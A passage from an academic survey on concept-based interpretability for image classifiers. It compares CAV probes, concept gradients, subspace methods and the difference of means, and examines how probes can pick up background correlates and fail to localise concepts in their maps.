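| ResNet-50 | Concept Gradients | 0.793 | 0.627 | 0.827 |
| VGG16 | CAV | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.628 |
| VGG16 | Concept Gradients | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.872 |

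The improvement is consistent, averaging about 8 points per photograph and 22 per species. But the annotations record what the bird looks like, not what the network used to identify it. The objection to concept frequency therefore also applies to recall, although the measure itself, unlike TCAR, depends on the classifier.

A synthetic experiment in the 2022 preprint by Bai and colleagues avoids this problem because the true effects are known. They trained a network to compute 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁, where each concept is the sine of a multiple of one input variable. Each concept's effect is therefore equal to its coefficient for every input. Concept Gradients estimated these effects with a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.0347 for the best of three CAV layers. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.06 and 0.19. Some of the CAV's error may come from its scaling.

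Both sines increase over the whole range of inputs, so a flat boundary in the inputs would perfectly separate high values of a concept from low ones, although Bai and colleagues present this example as a case where linear separability fails. The rate at which the concept changes varies with the input, so a linear probe can show whether a concept is present but still misjudge how much it contributes.

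A concept gradient is one number per picture, not a heatmap. To locate the concept in the picture, an analyst still has to attribute q to the pixels, as Crabbé and van der Schaar do with the concept density.

### Several directions or a subspace

A less drastic change is to keep linear functions but use more than one per concept. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) compute a separate vector for every picture. They fit one weight per channel so that the weighted sum of the feature maps reproduces a hand-drawn outline of the concept, such as a car. They then cluster the vectors and average each cluster to get a few directions that they can apply to new pictures.

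A good fit to a single outline is weak evidence, because in a layer with far more channels than cells, such as the last one of ResNet-50, some set of weights can usually reproduce any pattern of cells. Similarity between vectors from different pictures is better evidence. Vectors for cars clustered by distance. Two object detectors had separate clusters for near, mid-distance and distant cars, while four classifiers had only the first two. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lacked a cluster for distant cars because they had trained on pictures dominated by one object and had coarse feature maps in their deeper layers.

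The clusters do not prove that one direction is inadequate. When Mikriukov and colleagues compared how well the methods reproduced the outlines, the best-matching cluster vectors did about as well as a single vector trained on all the pictures, or slightly better. A plain average of all the vectors did worse than either. So for these objects, a network could represent distinguishable kinds of car and still have one direction that works for most of them.

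The vectors also depend on the background, because each one separates an object from its own surroundings. Pictures of people, for example, clustered by activity, such as tennis, skiing or surfing. An analyst who finds a cluster should therefore check whether it reflects a variety of the concept or a setting in which it occurs.

Mikriukov and colleagues raise a different objection to concept regions, that concepts can overlap. More than 20% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to another concept, and cars, trucks and buses were hard to separate in every network. No boundary, straight or curved, can cleanly divide two concepts where their activations coincide. This is less damaging to concept smoothness than they imply, because Crabbé and van der Schaar require a concept only to be *mostly* present in its region. Part of the overlap also arose because annotators had labelled some vehicles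 as both a car and a truck.

Another approach represents a concept by a subspace, meaning all the weighted sums of a few directions. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) groups activations into clusters and builds a subspace for each using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The length of the activations' projection onto the subspace measures how strongly the concept is present. Because length ignores sign, this measure solves the four-animal problem. The tiger and the zebra both have a length of about 1.4 when projected onto the line through them, while the lion and the cow have a length of zero.

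*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to image segments outlined by a separate segmentation model. The network processes each segment with the rest of the image masked, so the segment's activations do not depend on its surroundings. This gives much cleaner maps than enlarging a coarse grid, but the sharp edges come from the segmentation model and do not show how precisely the classifier locates the concept.

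They keep a concept's presence apart from its relevance to the class. In the last hidden layer, the activations a are a sum of one part per subspace and a remainder, a = a₁ + … + a_m + a_rest. The class score is linear there, so it splits in the same way:

s = w · a₁ + … + w · a_m + w · a_rest + β

where w holds the weights of the class and β is its constant. Unlike the attributions of Visual-TCAV, these contributions therefore add up to the prediction, with the remainder showing how much the concepts leave out.

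Both versions of MCD find their subspaces from recurring patterns, and a person then has to recognise and name what each subspace represents. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, also start without named examples, but choose the subspaces that matter most to the prediction instead of those with the most variation. This brings the explanation closer to what the classifier uses. But an analyst who wants to ask about stripes can't be sure that any of the subspaces will correspond to them.

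### When the probe computes the concept itself

The main objection to nonlinear probes is that a probe may learn to compute the concept itself, and we would wrongly credit the network. For example, we could train a second network to detect stripes directly from the pixels of a photograph. It could become very accurate, and a saliency map of its output could outline the stripes on every zebra, but we would learn nothing about the original classifier.

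Suppose the second network receives the activations of an early layer instead of the pixels. Early layers keep most of the information in a picture, so the second network could again succeed by carrying out steps that the classifier never takes. The map would be faithful to the second network and might locate the stripes correctly, but it would not show that the classifier's layer detects stripes, as a concept map is supposed to.

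A linear probe is less able to do this, because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. If recognising stripes requires detecting that dark and light bars alternate, an earlier part of the network must already have combined the bars. This is the strongest reason for preferring linear probes, and it doesn't depend on whether concepts are linear.

Linear probes can have this problem too. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict whether men with prostate cancer would die of it, then probed the network for the five grades that doctors assign to tumours. The probes used a linear kernel and reached 90 to 100% accuracy. They conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But a fixed rule determines the grade from two Gleason scores, which describe the tumour tissue, and the network received both scores as inputs. A suitable probe could compute the grade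 from the inputs alone, so the accuracy is weak evidence that the network rediscovered the grading system.

Bai and colleagues found that in their bird classifiers, fine-tuning more layers could make the concept model better at predicting concepts, but the importance estimates were best when it used the second-to-last layer. They describe a trade-off between capturing the concept well and using the activations the same way the classifier does. If several activations carry evidence of a yellow wing, the concept model may rely on some and the classifier on others. The gradients of the two models then point in different directions, and the concept seems less important than it is.

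The objection is more serious for some methods than for others. A fine-tuned copy of several layers can build elaborate new features, but a kernel density can't, because it only compares distances to a few hundred examples. Comparisons with an untrained copy of the network and with the raw pixels are more useful here than a comparison with shuffled labels, which doesn't detect the problem because shuffled labels give the probe no concept to compute.

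### The last-layer argument

Linearity is arguably more than a convenience in the last hidden layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w. If adding a concept such as stripes shifts the activations by δ, the score changes by w · δ, whatever else the picture contains. So if δ varies from picture to picture, the change in score generally varies too.

In the four-animal layer, let the zebra score be minus the sum of the two activations. It is 0 for a lion, −2 for a tiger and 2 for a zebra. Moving from the lion to either striped animal adds stripes, but the score falls by 2 for the tiger and rises by 2 for the zebra. Stripes therefore have no single contribution to "zebra" in this layer. A CAV would return one anyway, because *v* · w is the same for every picture. Bai and colleagues left the last hidden layer out of their synthetic CAV test for this reason.

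*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* similarly argues that subspaces are the most general structure that a linear final step can separate. This is a problem for concept regions, because kernel probes gained the most in the deepest layers, where the network can do the least with a curved region. For example, a kernel probe can find the striped animals in the last hidden layer, but no class score computed from that layer can be high for both tigers and zebras and low for both lions and cows.

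The argument requires a constant shift only in the part of the activations that the class score depends on. In the example where stripes moved the cup by (0, 1) and the curtain by (3, 1), a class score equal to the second activation would rise by 1 for both. A score equal to the first activation would rise by 0 for the cup and 3 for the curtain, even though a linear probe predicts stripes perfectly. A linear probe's success therefore does not guarantee that the concept has a constant effect on the class score.

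The argument is also limited for earlier layers, because the network processes their output non-linearly. Two units in the next layer can detect tigers and zebras separately, and a class score that adds them up would respond to stripes. A concept with no direction in an earlier layer can therefore have a consistent effect on the output. The argument still applies to the last feature maps of ResNet-50, because the network only averages them over positions before the final weighted sum, and averaging is linear. It does not apply to the feature maps of VGG16's last convolutional layer, because several non-linear steps follow them.

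Alternatively, each variety of a concept can have its own direction. Tiger stripes lower the zebra score and zebra stripes raise it, and both statements can be correct even though an average over "stripes" is meaningless. This keeps the explanation linear, but the concept no longer has a single number.

### A condition that could replace linear encoding

The second reply suggests a weaker requirement. The pictures with the concept should fall into a few groups, and for each group, one linear function of the layer's activations should separate new members from pictures without the concept. The four-animal layer meets this condition with one function for tigers and one for zebras. An analyst could make a map from each function and combine the maps by taking the brighter value in every cell, but should report each group's contribution to the class score separately.

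The number of groups has to stay small, because with one group per picture the method would memorise its examples and a perfect fit would again mean nothing. The analyst should fix the groups before testing, and add another only if doing so improves accuracy on new pictures by more than it would with shuffled labels.

Some concepts would fail even this condition, such as one whose pictures have activations surrounded by those of pictures without it. A kernel density could still map such a concept. For that map to describe the layer, the density should predict the concept on new pictures clearly better than the same kind of density built on the pixels or on an untrained network. This would justify a map of where the layer carries information about the concept, but not a single figure for the concept's contribution to a class, least of all in the last hidden layer.

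## Accurate probes that point at something else

A linear probe that classifies new pictures accurately may be using a feature of the layer that correlates with the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, cars usually stand on roads, so a direction that responds to roads can separate photographs with cars from photographs without them. A map made from that direction would highlight the road instead of the car, and this error could not be detected from the probe's accuracy.

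### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how accurate a probe can be when none of its training pictures contains the concept. They took the standard ResNet-50 probes for 148 concepts described earlier and ran each on more pictures without its concept until it had misclassified 50 as positive. They then trained a second probe for each concept, with these false positives as its positive examples and the standard probe's 50 negatives as its negatives. The second "horse" probe, for example, was trained without any pictures of horses. On new pictures with and without the concepts, the second probes still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard ones.

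The false positives suggest that the probes were responding to sky for "building", to the features of other animals for "dog", and to roads and buildings for "car". The vectors of the two probes for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees. The most similar pair of standard probes for two different concepts, countertop and toilet, reached only 0.54.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the concept. The 74% clearly supports the narrower claim that a probe can be fairly accurate even when trained without any example of its concept. The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence, because it is partly a product of the procedure. The false positives lie on the positive side of the first probe's boundary by definition, and the negatives all lie on the other side because the first probe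 separated its training pictures perfectly. The first probe would therefore classify the second probe's training pictures without error, whatever it detects. Even a probe that responded only to the shape of a car would produce false positives shaped like cars, and a second probe trained on those would resemble it. Repeating the procedure with a first probe trained on random labels would show how much similarity the selection alone produces.

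They also removed the shared part from the standard vector. If *v* is the standard vector and *u* the second one, both of length 1, the remainder is

*v* − (*u* · *v*) *u*

For "car", they generated images that activate each vector strongly. The images for *v* contained vegetation and road, which were much less prominent in the images for the remainder. This is a judgement by eye, but it doesn't depend on how similar the two vectors are.

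### Why accuracy rewards the surroundings

Even the most accurate linear probe for cars can depend more on roads than on cars. Suppose a layer has one activation for cars and one for roads. The car activation averages 1 in pictures with a car and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 around both averages, because cars can be small or half hidden. The road activation is 5 if there is a road and 0 if there is none. Roads appear in 80% of the pictures with cars and in 20% of those without. If half the pictures contain a car, the most accurate linear probe gives the car activation a weight of 1 and the road activation a weight of 0.55. A road adds 2.8 to the probe's score, while a car adds only 1 on average.

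This probe classifies 81% of the pictures correctly, while a probe that used only the car activation would classify 69% correctly. Training for accuracy therefore favours the probe that relies on roads. If we change the backgrounds so that roads appear equally often with and without cars, the accuracy of the probe that relies on roads falls to 58%, while that of the car-only probe stays at 69%.

Splitting the pictures into four groups reveals the problem without editing any of them. The first probe correctly classifies 97% of pictures of cars on roads and 97% of pictures with neither, but only 19% of pictures of cars away from roads and 19% of pictures of empty roads. An analyst who suspects that a probe is responding to something that often appears with the concept can run this test with a few dozen pictures from the two rare groups.

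### Swapping the backgrounds

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran the corresponding test on real photographs by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with random images that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of the standard probes fell from 0.829 to 0.551, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. These figures are averages over five repetitions, so the first differs slightly from the 81% above.

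Some of this loss may have other causes. A horse pasted onto a random scene looks unnatural, and the network may represent it less clearly. The new backgrounds may also shift the scores of all pictures in the same direction. The probe's threshold would then misclassify some pictures, even if pictures with horses still scored higher than pictures without them. Measuring how well the probe ranks the edited pictures would distinguish this shift from a failure to detect horses.

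A second kind of probe helps to judge how much of the loss was avoidable. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained it on hand-drawn outlines, or masks, instead of one label per picture. Each cell of the layer's grid contributes to the probe's score, and they adjusted the weights so that these contributions were high inside the object and low elsewhere. This probe scored only 0.633 on ordinary pictures, but with swapped backgrounds it still scored 0.590, higher than the standard probe. The edited pictures therefore still contained some usable evidence that the standard probe missed.

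### How much of the map falls on the object

The masks also allow a direct test of the concept map. For each picture with the concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took the map that divides the probe's score among positions, kept its positive values, and calculated the share that fell inside the object's outline:

mask score = (positive contributions inside the mask) / (all positive contributions)

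The average was 0.161 for the standard probe and 0.231 for the probe trained on masks. So about five sixths of the standard probe's evidence for a concept came from outside the object.

A uniformly bright map would get a score equal to the fraction of the picture that the object fills. Without knowing the objects' average size, we can't tell how much better 0.161 is than that baseline. The layer's grid is also coarse, and a cell beside a car may respond to the car. But these limits apply to every probe on the same layer, so the comparison between probes is sound.

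The table gives the averages for four ways of computing the vector. Each comes in two versions, one with a separate weight for every channel at every position and one with a single weight per channel shared by all positions.

| Vector | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds | Mask score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | separate | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Standard probe | shared | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
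| Probe trained on masks | separate | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Probe trained on masks | shared | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |
| Average of these two probes | separate | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 |
| Average of these two probes | shared | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 |
| Difference of means | separate | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Difference of means | shared | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |

Ordinary accuracy poorly predicts the two alignment results in the table. The probes trained on masks have the lowest accuracy but the best results on both tests. Averaging their vectors with the standard ones improves both results without lowering accuracy, so it is a good option when masks are available. Sharing the weights helps in almost every case and needs no extra data.

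Attribution maps can expose a misaligned probe. With separate weights, the probe for "building" often drew much of its evidence from an upper corner of the picture that contained no building. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that it was responding to sky as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. They find it odd that only the corner lit up, not the whole sky, and attribute this to the artificial values that convolutional networks add around the edges of a picture, which can mark a position as a corner. They tested neither idea, though covering the corner or turning the picture upside down would be an easy start. The map revealed the probe's error because it was faithful to the probe. Their other ways of visualising the vector did not readily reveal it.

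The probe directions still contain something specific to dogs, beyond their surroundings. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved activations along the "dog" direction, the scores of dog breeds rose in about 70% of cases, compared with about 50% for most other classes. This held for all the methods they compared. But the directions also contain other things, and the proportions cannot be determined from the probe's accuracy.

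### Accuracy and localisation can come apart

An earlier study by Lucieri and colleagues compared probe accuracy with map quality across three networks. They generated pictures of large shapes on a black background, as stand-ins for skin lesions, and placed smaller shapes such as stars, hexagons and ellipses inside them. Combinations of small shapes determined the class. For example, a hexagon with a star indicated the first class, and a pentagon with a tripod the second. Ten small shapes served as concepts, and the dataset records a circle around each one, which let the researchers score the maps.

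They kept the brightest 2% of pixels in each map and measured recall, the share of the concept's circle that these pixels covered. Occlusion maps had the highest average recall over the ten concepts, at 68%, while the two gradient methods reached 38% and 36%. With occlusion, recall exceeded 80% for most of the concepts that determined the class. The overlap between map and circle, as a share of their combined area, was at best 26%, so even the best maps were only roughly right.

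All the methods located concepts best in SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex of the three networks. But according to the published table, its probes were the least accurate, at 72.8%, compared with 81.1% for ResNet-50 and 85.7% for VGG16. The paper cites these accuracies as evidence that complex networks represent concepts better, which is the opposite of what the table shows. It correctly describes the table's other row, in which VGG16 is also the best at classifying the pictures, so swapped columns would not explain the mismatch. Either the row of probe accuracies is in the wrong order or the interpretation is mistaken. In any case, a result from only three networks would be weak evidence.

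A probe with low accuracy could still give good maps. Suppose a visible star always raises the probe's score by 1, but the score also varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 3 for unrelated reasons. The probe can then classify only about 57% of pictures correctly. But an occlusion map compares scores within one picture, where the unrelated part stays roughly constant, so covering the star still lowers the score by 1 and the map finds it.

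Lucieri and colleagues found the opposite case, an accurate probe with a misleading map, in photographs of celebrities. The probe for "sideburns" was over 80% accurate, but its maps marked beards. The maps for "goatee" and "moustache" rarely distinguished between the two. The maps for "bald" picked out foreheads and bald heads almost perfectly but often marked hats as bald too.

The most accurate probes were often for concepts closely tied to gender, which this network had learned to predict. That tie alone can make a probe accurate. In a test set with equal numbers of people with and without lipstick, if all the wearers are women and 80% of the others are men, a probe that detects only gender is 90% accurate for lipstick. The occlusion maps for "lipstick" highlighted the lips, which is evidence against a probe that relied on the whole face. But Lucieri and colleagues think the network had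 probably learned a more abstract notion of male and female lips. If so, the probe responds to whether the lips look male or female rather than to lipstick, and no mask score could detect the error because the map still highlights the correct region.

### The boundary's normal and the concept's direction

A probe's vector can also differ from the concept's direction when nothing accompanies the concept. The reason is geometric, and Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, illustrate it with two activations. A concept present in the amount y adds y × (1, 0). Something unrelated, which they call a distractor, adds ε × (1, 1), where ε varies from picture to picture. Brightness could be such a distractor. The activations are then

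y × (1, 0) + ε × (1, 1) = (y + ε, ε)

Subtracting the second activation from the first recovers y exactly, so the best separating weights are (1, −1), and a probe with these weights makes no errors. Their dot product is 1 with the concept signal, (1, 0), and 0 with the distractor. But the cosine similarity between the weights and the concept signal is 1/√2, so the weight vector is 45 degrees away from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

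The weights have to be perpendicular to the distractor, so the distractor largely determines their direction. If the distractor were (1, 0.2) instead, the weights would be (1, −5), about 79 degrees from the concept signal. If the distractor were (0, 1), the weights would be (1, 0), the same direction as the concept signal. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell from a linear model's weights alone which part of the input carries the signal.

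Unstructured noise pulls the weights back. Pahde and colleagues work this out for a distractor that varies along (sin φ, cos φ) with variance 1, plus independent noise of variance σ² in each activation. With the first weight fixed at 1, the second weight that best suppresses the unwanted variation is

w₂ = − sin φ cos φ / (σ² + cos² φ)

For φ = 45° and almost no independent noise, this gives the weights (1, −1) again. With σ² = 0.5, it gives (1, −0.5), which is 27 degrees away from the concept's direction. The more the distractor dominates, the further the probe's vector is from that direction.

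The scale of the activations has a similar effect. If we multiply one activation by 10, a logistic regression without a penalty on large weights divides that activation's weight by 10, which leaves all the predictions unchanged. But the shift that the concept causes in that activation grows tenfold. The probe is as accurate as before, but the angle between its vector and the concept's shift has changed. Pahde and colleagues note that analysts commonly skip the rescaling that would reduce this problem.

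The 45-degree angle matters for TCAV because a step along (1, −1) lowers the second activation, while adding the concept leaves it unchanged. Suppose a class score equals minus the second activation, so that the class favours dark pictures. A step along (1, −1) then raises the score for every picture, giving a TCAV score of 1, even though adding the concept does not change the class score. Pahde and colleagues simulated this kind of case with a model that was insensitive to the concept. As they rotated the distractor, the sensitivity measured with a probe's vector changed, while the sensitivity measured with the difference of means stayed at zero.

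The same vector, (1, −1), is ideal for a concept map. For example, a dark cell that contains the concept might have activations (1, 0), and a bright cell without it might have activations (3, 3). With these weights, the dark cell scores 1 and the bright cell scores 0, so the map highlights the cell that contains the concept. With the concept's own direction, (1, 0), the dark cell scores 1 and the bright cell scores 3, so the map highlights the wrong cell.

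### A remedy that helps with one kind of distractor

Pahde and colleagues propose the difference of means as a remedy, which predicts the activations from the concept label instead of the label from the activations. A distractor that is equally common with and without the concept adds the same amount to both means, so it cancels out.

One test used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds. A single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, defined each class, and all the other parts were random. A network that classifies these birds must use the defining part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With the difference of means, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in VGG16 and in EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network. With vectors from probes, they were closer to 0.5, although most of the probes were more than 90% accurate on new pictures. In ResNet-18, every method gave scores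 as far from 0.5 as possible.

Pahde and colleagues also made maps by multiplying the gradient of the class score by the concept vector at each position. Maps made with difference-of-means vectors highlighted the beak or wing, while maps made with probe vectors were noisy and had patches of the wrong sign. This agrees with the geometry above, because such a map measures how the class score changes with a step along the vector, rather than using the vector to detect the concept.

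The choice between a probe vector and the difference of means can affect how well a network is corrected. Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16 on photographs of skin lesions after adding a timestamp to some of the melanoma images, so the network learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut. They then trained it further with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp's direction. When every test image had a timestamp, the uncorrected network was 28% accurate. The correction raised this to 37% with the best of four probe vectors and to 69% with the difference of means. The difference of means beat the best probe by only 2 points in ResNet-50. With real sticking plasters instead of timestamps, its advantage was at most 1 point in the main networks they compared.

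In tests by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, however, the difference of means did not improve alignment. It scored slightly lower than the standard probe with swapped backgrounds (0.535 against 0.551) and on the mask score (0.143 against 0.161), as the table shows. It also scored lower when the weights were shared across positions.

These results are compatible because the two studies tested different kinds of distractor. The proofs by Pahde and colleagues assume that the distractor is unrelated to the concept label, and in FunnyBirds the other parts are random. In ordinary photographs, roads are more common when there are cars, so subtracting the means does not cancel the roads out. In the earlier example with 80% and 20%, the difference of means is (1, 3). A road then adds 15 to the score and a car adds 1, so the vector in effect detects roads. It correctly classifies 80% of ordinary pictures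 and 50% of those with swapped backgrounds. Both figures are slightly worse than the probe's, as in the real experiment.

Whether the probe or the difference of means holds up better when the backgrounds change depends on how strongly the surroundings move the activations. If a road raised its activation by 1 instead of 5, the difference of means would be (1, 0.6) and would hold up better than the probe. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may be why the difference of means did worse.

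Adding more pictures of the same kind does not fix the problem. If 99 out of 100 pictures with the concept also share another feature, the single exception barely changes their average, but a probe can adjust its boundary to classify it correctly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that adding training pictures, up to 250 of each kind, kept improving standard probes but not the difference of means.

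The difference between the two vectors is also a matter of degree. Schnoor and colleagues show that ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, gives almost exactly the direction of the difference of means when the penalty is heavy and both sets are the same size. With a light penalty, it can cancel distractors. An analyst who adjusts the penalty to improve accuracy therefore also changes which distractors affect the vector.

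### The negative examples are part of the concept

A CAV depends as much on the pictures that don't show the concept as on those that do. Suppose a layer has one activation for any kind of pattern, one for stripes and one for dots. Striped cloth gives (1, 1, 0), dotted cloth (1, 0, 1) and plain cloth (0, 0, 0). With plain cloth as the negative examples, the difference of means is (1, 1, 0), which separates striped from plain cloth perfectly. But dotted cloth scores 1 on this vector and striped cloth 2, so a map for "striped" would show dotted cushions at half the brightness of striped ones. With dotted cloth as the negatives, the vector is (0, 1, −1), which also separates its examples perfectly, and only striped cloth scores above zero.

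Schnoor and colleagues demonstrate the risk with an attack on a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. They altered a CAV to push the sensitivity scores of three classes towards signs they had chosen in advance. The attack operates on activations rather than real pictures, so it is a worst case. It does not measure how far an honest choice of negative examples would move the result.

In a more realistic case study, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The CAVs' accuracy was only 50 to 65% with random photographs of lesions as negatives. It rose to between 60 and 75% when the negatives were photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the sign.

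With the higher accuracy, the CAV for regular vessels became most similar to the one for irregular vessels, although the two signs are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this is because the two CAVs shared the same negatives. Both vectors had probably come to mean "vessels are visible", which is easier to detect than whether they are regular. Nicolson and colleagues decided that neither set of CAVs for these signs could support an explanation. An analyst who compared only the accuracies would have chosen the second set and labelled its maps "regular vessels".

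Using more negatives from the same source doesn't solve this, because it only makes the vector more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau show that the TCAV score may still be unstable. If the sensitivity for some pictures approaches zero as the vector stabilizes, tiny changes in the vector determine whether those pictures count as positive.

### Concepts that share a direction

Better examples can't always separate two concepts, because the network itself may represent them together. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, which generates pictures of simple objects with various shapes, colours and textures. They trained one network on pictures in which all combinations were equally common, a second on pictures in which only triangles could be red, and a third on pictures in which every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated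 in the first network and slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

Nothing in the third network's training data distinguishes the two concepts, so a shared direction is reasonable. The second network is more troubling, because its TCAV scores suggested that red objects count in favour of the class "striped triangles". The network probably did not need the colour, since it recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, and many of those presumably were not red. The score for "red" was high because its vector also pointed partly towards triangles. A concept map made from that vector could likewise respond to a blue triangle.

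The experiment doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from the network and how much from the probe's examples, because the negative examples resembled each network's training pictures. If the examples are the cause, adding blue triangles to the negatives would reduce the overlap. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts, such as colours, pointed away from each other, so the CAV for "red" partly measures the absence of blue and green.

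### Position and layer

When Nicolson and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures in which the concept appeared only on one side, its weights were large on that side and close to zero elsewhere. A map made from such a vector would not highlight the same object on the other side. In the melanoma study, the weights for "dark borders" were concentrated at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the training pictures raised the probe's accuracy but made the weights only slightly more even. Using the same weight for a channel at every position prevents this unevenness, which may partly explain why it improved alignment in the table above.

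High accuracy also doesn't prevent the conflicts between layers described earlier. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if, for every picture, adding the first in an earlier layer has the same effect as adding the second in a later one. They prove that this requires the part of the network between the layers to be a linear function plus a component that repeats with each step along the first CAV. A unit that replaces negative values with zero doesn't meet this requirement. Raising its input by 1 changes its output from 2 to 3 in one picture but leaves it at 0 in another, where the input rises from −1 to 0.

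In Elements, probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested, but for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score of "cross" was positive in one layer and negative in the next. In a ResNet-50, probes for stripes were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested, but stripes scored as evidence for "tiger" and "leopard" only in a layer near the end. Such conflicts were a minority. Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between layers from 0, for an even split, to 1, for full agreement, and the averages were 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the ResNet-50.

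Both vectors could respond only to crosses while the network processes the two steps differently, so this inconsistency does not prove that either vector is misaligned. But it does mean that we can't use accuracy to choose a layer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers in which the "dog" direction no longer favoured dog breeds, although probes generally become more accurate with depth. They suspect that analysts who pick the most accurate layer sometimes pick a less aligned one, but they have not yet compared layers systematically. Choosing the layer by its accuracy on pictures with swapped backgrounds would address this directly, but analysts would have to outline the objects in the test pictures.

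## Detecting a concept in an image and locating it

A layer can linearly encode a concept, such as a car, at the image level or the position level. Image-level encoding means that one linear function of the layer's activations separates pictures with a car from pictures without one. If the encoding is position-level, one linear function of the activations in a single cell of the layer's spatial grid detects whether the part of the picture under that cell shows a car. Analysts usually train a probe with one label per picture, which tests only image-level encoding. They then read the map cell by cell, which assumes position-level encoding. Visual-TCAV (De Santis et al.) relies on this assumption.

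### What a pooled probe leaves open

Many probes receive each channel's average over the grid, an operation known as average pooling. Let F(s) be the list of channel values at position s, N the number of positions, *w* the probe's weights and *b* its constant. The score is then

*w* · [ (1/N) Σₛ F(s) ] + *b* = (1/N) Σₛ [ *w* · F(s) + *b* ]

The two sides are equal because a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sums, and averaging *b* over N positions gives *b*. The probe's score for the picture is therefore the mean of the scores it would give each cell, and labels for whole pictures constrain only that mean.

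Suppose three networks each have a layer with one channel and a 2 by 2 grid. A picture shows a car at the top left, and the layers produce these activations:

| | Top left (car) | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

If pictures without a car give zeros everywhere, a probe with weight 1 and constant −0.5 scores 0.5 with a car and −0.5 without one in all three networks, so it classifies every picture correctly. But the map highlights the car only in network A. It highlights the whole picture in network B and the opposite corner in network C.

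The same freedom exists within a single network. With 100 training pictures and 2,048 channels, as in the ResNet-50 experiments described earlier, the pooled activations span at most 100 dimensions. At least 1,948 independent changes to *w* therefore leave every training score unchanged. Such a change can still raise the scores of some cells and lower others by amounts that cancel within each picture. The training procedure selects one of the vectors that give the same training scores, but its criteria are unrelated to location.

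Pooling can also hide a concept that single cells encode well. Suppose a small star fills one of 49 cells and raises that cell's score from 0 to 1, while every cell's score also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 classifies more than 99% of cells correctly. But the star raises the image's mean score by only 0.02, and that mean has a standard deviation of 0.03, so a pooled probe is right about 64% of the time. Reporting a star whenever any cell exceeds 0.65 is right about 97% of the time. So a pooled probe's failure to detect a small object is a poor reason to reject a map.

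### Position in a convolutional network

Network C is algebraically possible, but the design of a convolutional network makes it unlikely. Each cell depends on a limited neighbourhood in the previous layer, and the layer uses the same weights at every position. If a car moves 32 pixels to the right, the response it causes in the last layer of ResNet-50 moves about one cell to the right. A channel that responds to cars will therefore usually respond near the car.

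Each layer widens the region that a cell depends on, so a cell in the last layer of ResNet-50 can in principle depend on a region more than 400 pixels wide, about twice the width of a typical input picture. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that most of the influence comes from a much smaller, roughly bell-shaped region. A bright cell therefore usually reflects what lies beneath it, though it may also reflect something next to it. The artificial values around the edges can also distort a map, as they may have done with the "building" probe.

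Learning a concept's direction from parts of pictures can bring it closer to position-level encoding. *ConEx* compares concept vectors built from outlined regions with vectors built from whole pictures, as in Visual-TCAV, and keeps the rest of its method fixed. The insertion test reveals pixels in the order in which the final map ranks them and records how quickly the class probability rises. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and records how quickly the probability falls. Vectors from outlined regions scored 59.2 on insertion, where higher is better, compared with 57.0 for vectors from whole pictures. On deletion, where lower is better, the scores were 8.3 and 10.6. The gain is modest but appears on both measures. Both measures evaluate the combined map for a class, so they give only indirect evidence that each concept appears in the right place.

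Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, go further and fit a separate equation for every cell. For each class, a language model proposes 25 concepts, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP, the model trained on pictures with captions, then estimates where each concept is. To do this, the method draws a small red circle at one position of the grid, measures how well the picture now matches the concept's name, and repeats this at every position. These scores form a matrix S with one row per cell and one column per concept. The method keeps S fixed and looks for a matrix W, with one direction per concept, such that

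A ≈ S Wᵀ

where each row of A holds the classifier's activations in one cell. For a new picture, it keeps W fixed and finds the amounts of each concept that best rebuild the activations in each cell. Those amounts are the concept maps.

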